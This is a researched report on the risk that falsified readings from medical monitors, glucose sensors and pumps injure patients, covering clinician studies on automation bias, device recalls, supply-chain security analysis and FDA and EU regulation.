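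A false low blood pressure reading is dangerous because nurses treat low pressure with drugs such as norepinephrine, which can harm someone whose pressure is normal. The first patient, played by an actor, was 89, had recently had a heart attack and was already receiving such a drug. If the nurse gave more, the actor complained of headache and dizziness while the monitor kept showing low pressure.

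| What the nurse was doing at the end | Nurses |
|---|---|
| Had rejected the readings and planned to call technical support | 10 |
| Had rejected the readings and was looking for the fault alone | 2 |
| Had stopped treating, without clearly rejecting the readings | 4 |
| Was still treating the false low pressure | 4 |

A few nurses voiced doubts during the roughly four minutes when one, two or three monitors were sounding, but none rejected the readings. All 12 who rejected them did so after the sixth alarm, when the colleague was also dropping hints. One of the 12 did so without any hints, and six others without the strongest hint, a remark that something might be wrong with the monitoring system. The eight nurses who never rejected the readings had all heard that remark.

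Only five nurses measured the pressure by hand, and four of them were among the 12. The fifth found that the display was wrong, could not work out why, and gave up.

The simplest estimate of $d$ from this table is 4 in 20, but at least seven nurses gave unneeded treatment at some point, including two who later reversed it. The sample is also small, and 4 in 20 is compatible with a true share of about 6 to 44 percent.

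The simulation was harder for the nurses than real life in some ways and easier in others. It lasted only minutes, and the supervising doctor was available only by telephone. On a real ward, a second person might have arrived and asked why a patient with such low blood pressure was chatting. But Willing and colleagues deliberately made the final phase extreme, with six patients in crisis at once. None of the nurses had ever seen anything like it, and it was a strong clue that the equipment was at fault. A single false reading at one bed would not give that clue. The false values also stayed the same whatever the nurse did, because the imagined attacker could not see the patients' real data.

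The readings also made healthy patients look ill, so the alarms brought a nurse to the bed. Willing and colleagues expect that staff would find it harder to detect a monitor that hid a patient's symptoms, and might notice nothing until the patient was critically ill. Nobody seems to have tested that case with real staff.

The simulation involved no predictive model. A model would probably have made the error harder to find, because a nurse can check a blood pressure with a cuff, but to check a risk score she would have to know which inputs produced it and measure those again. The patient safety experts the team consulted recommended measuring manually from the first alarm on, which takes little effort and works equally well for a faulty sensor.

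### Reading an ECG from another building

A doctor who reads ECGs remotely usually has the trace and the software's interpretation of it. Doctors often overrule the software. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compares the software's version of 159,630 reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the version finalised by a doctor. The doctors had changed 31.3 percent of the reports. They deleted the software's finding of damage to the front wall of the heart from 44.6 percent of the reports that contained it.

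The share of reports that doctors changed fell from 42.2 percent in 2011 and 2012 to 18.4 percent in 2023. Chiu and colleagues think better software may explain this, which is plausible, but doctors would also have changed fewer reports if they had come to trust the software more. The number of edits is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent of the reports, compared with 41.5 percent for those with 16 to 23 years.

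*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) reports that about 39 percent of automatic readings in 526 patients were wrong. This is well above 18 percent, but the patients differed, and the 18 percent figure counts any change of wording rather than errors.

*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (2025), an article on automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine suggests), describes research from 2004 on ECGs that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Doctors left more than two-thirds of the labels uncorrected. In a third of all the mislabelled cases, the patient received drugs for the wrong diagnosis, including drugs that prevent clotting. Presumably far fewer patients bled or suffered some other injury. The software has improved since 2004, but according to the article, greater accuracy may make doctors less watchful.

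In all of this research the trace was genuine, so a doctor who read it carefully could see that the software was wrong. A doctor could also catch the error with the subtly altered ECGs that misled a neural network, because specialists still saw the right rhythm in them. But when the trace is a clean recording from another time or another patient, a doctor can read it carefully and find nothing wrong, and has to notice that it does not fit the patient's symptoms or an earlier ECG.

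### Wrong advice from software

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care unit in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor examined a mannequin, a monitor and a chart, chose doses, and then saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them unsafe by suggesting extreme doses.

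The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent if requests for a senior opinion are counted. They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe ones, so they may have stopped some of the unsafe ones out of general caution, not because they recognized a particular mistake.

The 83 percent figure is too optimistic for altered readings. In the experiment, the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure and, most importantly, the monitor and chart were correct. A doctor who has already settled on a sensible dose can see that the software's is far off. But if the blood pressure on the screen is false, the doctor will choose a dose using the same false number, and a model that used it may well agree. That agreement would reassure the doctor without being evidence that the dose is safe.

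Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded where they looked. The doctors glanced at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not glance more often at the monitor or the chart. They apparently judged the advice without going back to the data behind it. That was good enough in this study, but it is a poor way to catch a false input.

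In other experiments people deferred much more:

- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. The group with sound advice scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent.
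- *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7 to 19.8.

Neither experiment used readings from a monitor. The mammogram readers saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, much as an altered reading in a hospital would follow many accurate ones.

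Clinicians might notice over time that a model's predictions do not match what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 doctors and 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The doctors saw each outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

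The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with the favourable label and to 56 percent of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the doctors failed to realise that the drug had no effect.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the harm from a wrong output. Among 30 patients with the unfavourable label, about 10 fewer received the drug than among 30 with the favourable one. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more patients in the unfavourable group stayed ill. However, the doctors knew nothing else about the patients, whereas in practice a doctor has a history and an examination to go on. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) adds that the effect may be weaker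 in specialties where doctors adjust treatment constantly, which is more typical of intensive care than of general practice.

Clinicians who work with highly automated systems may also become less able to detect errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, raises this concern but found little research that had tested it over time.

### Alarms that staff no longer answer

An alarm helps a patient only if staff respond to it. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies and describes units with 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false. In one study, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Much of this evidence is self-reported by nurses, and the review included studies regardless of quality. But it also describes specific deaths, including one in which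 staff turned the alarms off after an operation, did not turn them back on, and missed that the patient was struggling to breathe.

*Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses* (2025) cites a US accreditation body's record of 80 deaths in 98 alarm-related events between 2009 and 2012.

When altered readings signal a false crisis, alarm fatigue can protect the patient from unnecessary treatment, because the nurse may silence the alarm. When they hide a real crisis, alarm fatigue leaves the nurse with less attention for a patient who seems stable. It also weakens technical defences, since a warning about a failed integrity check is one more alarm on a ward where most alarms need no action.

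### Glucose sensors that read too low

The closest real evidence on false readings and injury comes from a manufacturing fault rather than an attack. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could show values lower than the wearer's true glucose. Internal tests had revealed the problem, which the company traced to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States.

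Someone who sees a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar they do not need or skip insulin they do need, which raises their glucose. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe events potentially associated with the fault, including 57 in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all outside the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists reports of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026 and places the recall in the most serious class.

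These reports do not prove that the sensors caused the injuries, because people with diabetes also have dangerous highs when their sensors work. But with several hundred reports tied to one fault, it is hard to doubt that false glucose readings can lead people to make wrong decisions, and that some of those decisions hurt them. For glucose, then, both $d$ and $h$ are very probably above zero.

The size of $h$ is much less clear. Abbott estimated that about half of the 3 million US sensors had expired or been used, so the 57 US reports come to roughly one for every 26,000 of those sensors. Only some of them read low, so the risk from a faulty sensor is higher than that. Some injuries also go unreported, which raises the risk further.

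Both Abbott and the FDA told users to check with a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading did not match their symptoms or expectations. This advice is sound, but it depends on the wearer noticing a mismatch. The FDA describes the sensors as a replacement for blood glucose tests in most treatment decisions, so their main convenience comes from removing the independent check. If readings are moderately too low day after day, they may never seem odd enough for the wearer to check them.

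The fault resembles an attack mainly in its effect on the wearer. As with any sensor fault, an authentication tag would not have helped. The errors lasted for an extended period and affected many people, while a deliberate alteration might last an hour and affect one. They were also in the opposite direction from the false high readings in the glucose simulation. False high readings can lead to too much insulin, which can make a person lose consciousness within hours, so the Abbott reports may understate the danger of such readings.

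### A pump that stops by itself

A second recall involves insulin pumps that act on their own false signals. Certain Tandem Mobi pumps can detect a blockage where there is none and suspend insulin, according to the FDA notice relayed by Newsroom America (2026). Delivery stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries. The manufacturer knew of no deaths as of 28 October 2026.

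This was also a device fault, not an attack, and the false signal concerned the tubing rather than glucose, so the case serves here as evidence about pumps. Stopping is the cautious response to a suspected blockage, and the pump sounded an alarm each time, so users were far more likely to notice the problem than they would be with a believable false glucose value. More than a thousand people were still seriously harmed. Someone who sleeps through the alarm, or ignores it after several false ones that day, gets no insulin.

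These injuries are a reason for a pump that distrusts a reading to fall back on its preset background dose and not simply stop.

### Would anyone do it?

The remaining dispute is mostly about $A$, the number of serious attempts in a year.

In August 2018, days after McAfee showed false vital signs at a security conference, Pharmaceutical Technology quoted two security specialists who thought ordinary patients had nothing to fear. Javvad Malik of AlienVault said the attack needed physical access to the patient and an extra device, so nobody could carry it out remotely. Lee Munson of Comparitech considered such attacks very unlikely because they are complex and carry an "extremely high risk of being caught".

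Munson's point has held up better than Malik's. The Contec monitors have a hidden outside connection, so an intruder does not always have to be in the building. The risk of being caught still deters visitors and employees, but it is less of a deterrent to someone in another country.

That distant attacker usually wants money, and secretly changing one patient's heart rate doesn't earn any. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, puts pressure on a whole hospital at once and works only if the victim knows about it. Willing and colleagues suggest that an extortionist might falsify a ward's monitors to prove that the threat is real, or to distract the hospital's technicians from another attack. An attacker who wants attention would probably cause something conspicuous, like the six simultaneous alarms in the simulation, and staff were most likely to recognise that kind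 of alteration.

Ransomware has already hurt patients by making data unavailable. An attack in September 2020 shut down emergency care at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. In June 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result, after a 2024 ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in US hospitals from 2016 to 2021. A hospital therefore has good reason to prioritize restoring its systems quickly over authenticating every heart rate, although isolating the monitors' network helps with both.

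As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of an altered reading injuring a patient. Willing and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had observed such an attack in practice, and the agencies knew of no injuries from the Contec flaws. A recall dated 2 December 2026 covers Abbott's Lingo glucose app, partly because of a security vulnerability. Recall Atlas' entry, *Lingo Biosensor App recall* (2026), mentions neither an attack nor an injury.

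How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Abbott could link hundreds of injuries because the devices involved came from the same production line. A false reading in a single patient would probably be recorded as a sensor error or a sudden deterioration.

If injuries happen at random and no case is published in ten years, the true rate of recognised and published cases is below 3 in ten years, or 0.3 a year, with 95 percent confidence. If people recognised and published only one injury in a hundred, the limit on actual injuries would be 30 a year worldwide. The ten years and the one in a hundred are both assumptions, but even 30 a year is far below the 860 injuries reported for one sensor fault.

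The best argument on the other side is that past rates can mislead if attackers' abilities change. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that unreleased models helped find weaknesses in internet cryptography, which suggests how good AI systems have become at this work. Someone who lacks the skill to find a flaw in a monitor may soon be able to use software to find one. Manufacturers can use the same systems to find flaws first, but that helps little with a twenty-year-old monitor whose maker no longer issues updates.

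Lack of skill was probably never the main obstacle, however. For years, capable people could have exploited unprotected equipment like the monitor that McAfee tested, but they also needed access to the network and a reason to hurt a patient. AI may make access easier, since it can also look for weak points in a hospital's other computers. It does much less to give people a reason to hurt a patient, so the number of attempts will probably grow more slowly than the number of people who could make one.

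## Judging and regulating the security of the whole chain

Manufacturers and regulators have little influence over how many people try to alter a reading. They can affect whether an attempt succeeds, but each manufacturer controls only the parts it makes. For example, a company may thoroughly test its insulin-dosing app, but a patient may connect the app to another company's glucose meter that accepts false values. The patient is then in danger even though the app itself is secure. This is a system risk, meaning that it depends on how connected parts work together, so a correct assessment of one part can still be misleading about the safety of the whole system.

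### A meter, a phone and a dosing app

Elnawawy and colleagues discuss Dreamed Advisor Pro, an app that recommends insulin doses. It works with every approved finger-prick meter and with nine models of continuous glucose sensor from several companies. If its users own 20 different models of phone, there are 180 possible combinations of phone and sensor, not counting meters, pumps or software versions. The app's maker cannot test them all, and two users' setups may have quite different security weaknesses.

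In one example, a flaw in the meter lets someone change its values, while a flaw in the phone lets someone read data but not change it.

| Part | Flaw | Judged alone | Judged in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose meter | Someone can change its values | Serious | Serious, because the app bases doses on them |
| Phone | Someone can read its data | Minor, mainly a privacy problem | More serious, because meal times and past doses make it easier to choose a believable false value |
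| Dosing app | None known | Safe | Unsafe, because it calculates the right dose for the wrong glucose value |

If the phone's maker postpones repairing a minor flaw and the app's maker does nothing, both have acted reasonably given what they know. In the five-step argument, $p_1$ and $p_2$ depend mostly on the meter and its radio link, $p_3$ on the app, and $p_4$ and $p_5$ on the app and the patient. No single company can estimate the product $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5$.

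Judging the whole chain can also make a flaw look less serious. The flaw in the meter matters much less if the app asks for a second measurement from a different meter before recommending a large dose.

Automated insulin systems increasingly combine parts from different makers. The FDA has designations for pumps, sensors and dosing algorithms that can communicate reliably and securely with other companies' products. Mitra and colleagues list seven approved systems, five of which contain parts with these designations. One of them, Twiist, combines a pump from Deka, an algorithm from Tidepool and Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor. Abbott's 2025 recall for false low readings included this sensor model. If such a sensor read too low, another organisation's algorithm could withhold insulin that the patient needed, even if the algorithm worked as designed and the parts communicated securely.

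### What the surveys of marketed devices found

For their 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues picked 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2022. For variety, they chose equal numbers of devices sold as software alone and as software with hardware, and covered 13 of the FDA's 15 medical specialties. For each device, they identified the type of algorithm, searched for published attacks on that type, and estimated the worst harm a wrong output could do. They rated an error as potentially fatal if the device was used in emergencies and an expert would have no time to check the output.

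Most of the algorithms were of types that researchers had caused to make errors by altering their inputs. A few were of types that someone could corrupt during training. This is a bigger concern in hospitals, where one set of equipment collects data from many patients.

Much of this rests on inference. The team worked from the public summaries that manufacturers file with the FDA, and if neither the summary nor the company's website named the algorithm, they inferred it from the device's task. For GI Genius, which is used to find lesions in the digestive tract, they assumed a neural network because a published paper had used one for the same job. They acknowledged that a published attack on a type of algorithm does not prove that a particular product is vulnerable.

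Mitra and colleagues found that 11 of 15 devices were open to false data through connected equipment. This finding comes from the same research group's manual analysis and has the same limitation. They mark at least seven of the 15 algorithms as best guesses, and their account of the equipment is also partly guesswork. For d-Nav, for example, they list general weaknesses in Android as the route of attack, but an up-to-date phone may not have them. The study did not test whether anyone could feed the 11 devices a false value, so they are best understood as products whose makers should examine the connected equipment.

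Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries for the machine-learning devices on the FDA's list, which had passed 1,000 devices by the end of 2024. More than 65 percent of the summaries either gave no information about how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but mentions have become more common since.

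This figure is weaker evidence about security than it looks, because a summary is a short public extract and may leave out a long security file that the manufacturer gave the FDA. Mitra and colleagues also apply a demanding standard, since they consider existing assessment methods insufficient for connected machine-learning systems in general. In addition, 76.5 percent of the devices are for radiology, so the figure mostly describes software that analyses images. The figure is better evidence about disclosure, which matters because a hospital cannot judge a chain if it knows nothing about the parts.

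The equipment around a device may well be less secure than the device itself. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of 966 medical products that found 993 vulnerabilities, 741 of them in health IT applications. Attack code was publicly available for 160 of the 993. Like Cynerio's 53 percent, the count covers vulnerabilities of every kind, many of which may not affect readings.

### Starting from the injury

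System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) starts with a possible injury and works backwards, whereas security teams usually start with a part and look for its flaws. It comes from a school of safety engineering that attributes accidents to inadequate control of the whole system as well as to failed parts. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. In an automated insulin system, the algorithm controls the pump, the pump affects the patient's glucose, and the sensor reports the result to the algorithm. If a reading is altered, the algorithm bases its later decisions on false information about the patient.

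Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, divide the method into five steps. An insulin system can serve as an illustration:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury from a wrong dose of insulin.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. One is that the pump delivers insulin while the patient's glucose is already low.
3. List the control actions, which here include starting, changing and stopping delivery.
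4. Work out when each action would be unsafe. Raising the dose is unsafe if the reading behind it is falsely high.
5. Set constraints that keep the hazard from causing the loss. For example, the system must not give a large dose on the strength of one unconfirmed reading.

The constraint in the last step protects the patient whether the false reading came from an attacker or a bad sensor, which is an advantage over a list of software flaws. However, the method depends on the diagram, so it does not cover a device that the patient connects but the analyst did not draw.

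According to Hallajiyan and colleagues, manufacturers can manage the first three steps because they know their product and how clinicians use it. The last two need security expertise, which developers of medical software often lack.

### A tool that looks for weak points

The program SAMD automates much of this work. It reads a device's documents, lists the technologies that the device and its connected equipment use, and searches a public database for known vulnerabilities in them. A large language model then selects the vulnerabilities that could let in false data and describes how each could affect the patient, so that the manufacturer can decide what to fix.

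Hallajiyan and colleagues tested it on five devices that the FDA had cleared.

| Device | What it does | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
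| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

They report three figures, which they checked in different ways:

- SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents, a score of 100 percent. The researchers checked this against the documents by hand. Manufacturers keep many technologies confidential, however, so the real devices contain more than 30.
- Its selection of vulnerabilities had a precision of 63.2 percent, because manual review confirmed 36 of the 57 it selected. For d-Nav and Oxehealth, the two devices that work with glucose, pulse or breathing, the figure is only 12 of 26, or 46 percent.
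- Its scenarios were 95.3 percent accurate, according to two other language models acting as judges. A scenario counted as correct only if both judges accepted every step.

The 95.3 percent is the unweighted average of the five percentages in the table, so the single scenario for KIDScore D3 counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR. Of all 36 scenarios, 32 were correct, or 89 percent. The team had also removed the 21 wrongly selected vulnerabilities before generating any scenarios. A manufacturer that ran the program without this check would also get scenarios for those vulnerabilities.

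A missed vulnerability is worse than a false alarm, which matters less here than on a ward because an engineer can discard it in a few minutes. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities that SAMD had rejected and found no mistakes. This is encouraging, but there could still be about a dozen mistakes among all 108, in which case SAMD would have caught only three-quarters of the relevant vulnerabilities. SAMD also looked at no more than the ten newest entries for each technology, so it could miss older flaws that may still matter because hospitals keep equipment for decades.

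SAMD's clearest benefit is speed. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that an analyst would need about five and a half hours to assess IDx-DR, while SAMD needed about three minutes. They still recommend a final human review. Newer language models have since overtaken the ones used in the test, so a version built today would probably do better.

Manufacturers cannot always fix a vulnerability once it is found. No fix existed yet for 14 of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities. If the flaw is in someone else's product, the maker of the medical software can warn users, add its own check or stop supporting that product.

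### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

On 3 February 2026 the US FDA issued a new version of its security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replacing the one from June 2025. The guidance makes recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. It covers devices with and without AI.

The guidance defines a "medical device system" as the device and whatever it connects to, such as hospital networks, other devices and update servers, and asks manufacturers to assess risks in that setting. A thermometer that feeds an automatic treatment needs many more protections than a simple one that connects to nothing.

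The FDA names five security objectives:

- Authenticity, which in this guidance includes integrity.
- Authorization, so that only people and devices with permission can use a function.
- Availability.
- Confidentiality.
- Secure and timely updates.

The FDA's recommendations on readings in transit are close to what the evidence in earlier sections would suggest. Manufacturers should assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages. This means taking the first step of the five-step argument as given and blocking the second. They should also verify the integrity of all incoming data and not rely on cyclic redundancy checks for security. The FDA gives the link between a continuous glucose monitor and an insulin pump as one example of where a receiver most needs to verify the source of its data.

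The FDA also cautions in its guidance that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity, and therefore recommends checking, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. Manufacturers should also consider how a device responds when authentication fails, but the FDA lets them decide, for example, whether a monitor should then show a doubtful heart rate or none.

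The FDA wants manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness rather than how likely an attack is, because it considers that nobody can calculate that likelihood from past incidents. In the expression for expected injuries, this approach concentrates on the $p$ values and leaves out $A$, the number of attempts. This is sensible for a device designer, because $A$ is unknown and could rise during the 20 years a monitor stays in use. It is less helpful to a hospital choosing between replacing old monitors and improving its backups, because that decision depends heavily on $A$.

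The FDA also recommends that manufacturers describe how their devices would withstand or respond to an attack that could harm several patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient.

The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can act on it when reviewing a product. One example in the guidance is alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably not accept the software as equivalent to a product already on sale, which would block the usual route to market.

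### Section 524B

The binding part of the US rules is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress passed it in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA counts devices with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect, so nearly every modern monitor and glucose sensor qualifies.

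A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device has to:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure, and provide updates, as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device.

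The list of components helps uncover hidden software, such as the copies of Mirth Connect inside other suppliers' products. The law requires the manufacturer to give the list to the FDA, and the guidance recommends giving it to users too. A hospital with these lists can search them when someone discovers a new flaw.

The law is less clear about how far the manufacturer's duty extends to a sensor that another company makes and the patient chooses. The FDA's examples of related systems are mostly things the manufacturer controls, such as its update servers, though they also include connections to hospital networks. The guidance covers such sensors more clearly, but only as a recommendation.

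### Rules for the predictive model

The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. It lists model evasion, which includes adversarial examples, among the security risks of machine learning. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made the final version one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI. It published a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026), but the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*. A senator has also released draft legislation that would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

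The rules on device changes have a gap that affects predictive models. The February guidance lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, so the manufacturer can submit much less security information. This is reasonable for most software, but a model's weaknesses depend partly on its training data. In the glucose simulation, versions of one network trained on different patients differed widely in how easily false readings misled them. Retraining a model could therefore make it easier to mislead even if nothing else changed.

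Manufacturers can also agree on some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Such a plan would be a natural place to commit to testing each new version with altered readings.

Some predictive software may not go through device review. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes how the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. This approach relies on the clinician to catch mistakes, but a clinician can follow every step of a model's reasoning and still miss that the heart rate it used was false.

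### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. If they intend a device for use with other equipment, the whole combination has to be safe, including the connections. This comes closer to a legal duty to judge the whole chain than section 524B does, though it is less clear how the requirement applies to a combination that the patient puts together without the manufacturer's approval.

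The EU's 2024 AI Act adds rules for the model itself. In its original form, it treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. High-risk systems must withstand attempts to manipulate them, and the Act specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err, known as adversarial examples, which few laws address so directly.

The duties for AI in regulated products were due to apply in August 2027, but the EU changed the dates when it amended the AI Act in 2026. Wery (2026), in *IA*, explains that the deal negotiators reached in May set a new calendar and removed double regulation. Parliament approved the deal in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval at the end of that month. The Act now applies in part and will take full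 effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

The removal of double regulation matters to makers of medical devices because their products already have their own safety law. The duty to resist manipulated inputs may apply to them through that law instead of directly through the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. She finds the Act too demanding, but if she is right about the amendments, manufacturers should expect the security duties to apply largely as written.

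### Equipment already in use

None of these laws requires a hospital to stop using an old monitor. Section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits a device for review, so a monitor that the FDA cleared in 2022 falls outside it until the maker changes the product enough to need a new submission. A hospital that keeps that monitor for 15 years could still be using it in 2037, even if its maker never had to meet the requirements. The EU rules have similar limits. The AI Act, as passed, covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. A 2023 extension also gave makers of many older medical devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the Medical Device Regulation.

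The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess new vulnerabilities for every version still in use, including products they no longer sell. When support ends, the manufacturer should have a process, announced in advance, for transferring the remaining risk to the user, and should consider whether the user can take it on. A hospital can isolate an unsupported monitor from its network, but a patient with an unsupported oximeter at home can do little except stop using it or buy another, so transferring the risk mainly ensures that the patient knows about the problem.

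Regulators rely on warnings and recalls for the oldest equipment, as with the Contec monitors. These come only after someone has found a flaw, and they work only if the hospital or patient acts on the notice.

### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a patient is injured because a glucose value of 62 reached a dosing app as 162. The meter's maker might argue that the app should have flagged such a sudden jump. The app's maker might reply that the meter should have protected its messages, and both might blame the patient's old phone.

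The FDA describes device security as a responsibility that manufacturers, health care facilities, providers and patients share. This helps settle who should do what to prevent an incident, but not who pays after one. In the United States, that is mainly a question for state law and the courts. Hallajiyan and colleagues, who are engineers, warn that the company whose software produces the clinical decision may be liable for failing to anticipate false inputs from other equipment. No injury from an altered reading is publicly known, so there seems to be no case that would test their warning.

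The EU's new Product Liability Directive will clarify liability for products sold after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's cybersecurity, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, when deciding whether it was defective. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A company whose defective product contributed to the injury cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the attacker.

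The patient still has to show what happened, which may be harder than finding someone to sue. The FDA recommends that devices detect and log security events and store the logs elsewhere, but an ordinary log from the app would contain only the reading of 162 that it received. If the sensor had signed each reading and the app had kept the signed messages, an investigator could check whether the sensor sent 162 or someone changed the reading on the way. An authentication tag would be weaker evidence in a dispute between two companies, because both devices hold the key.
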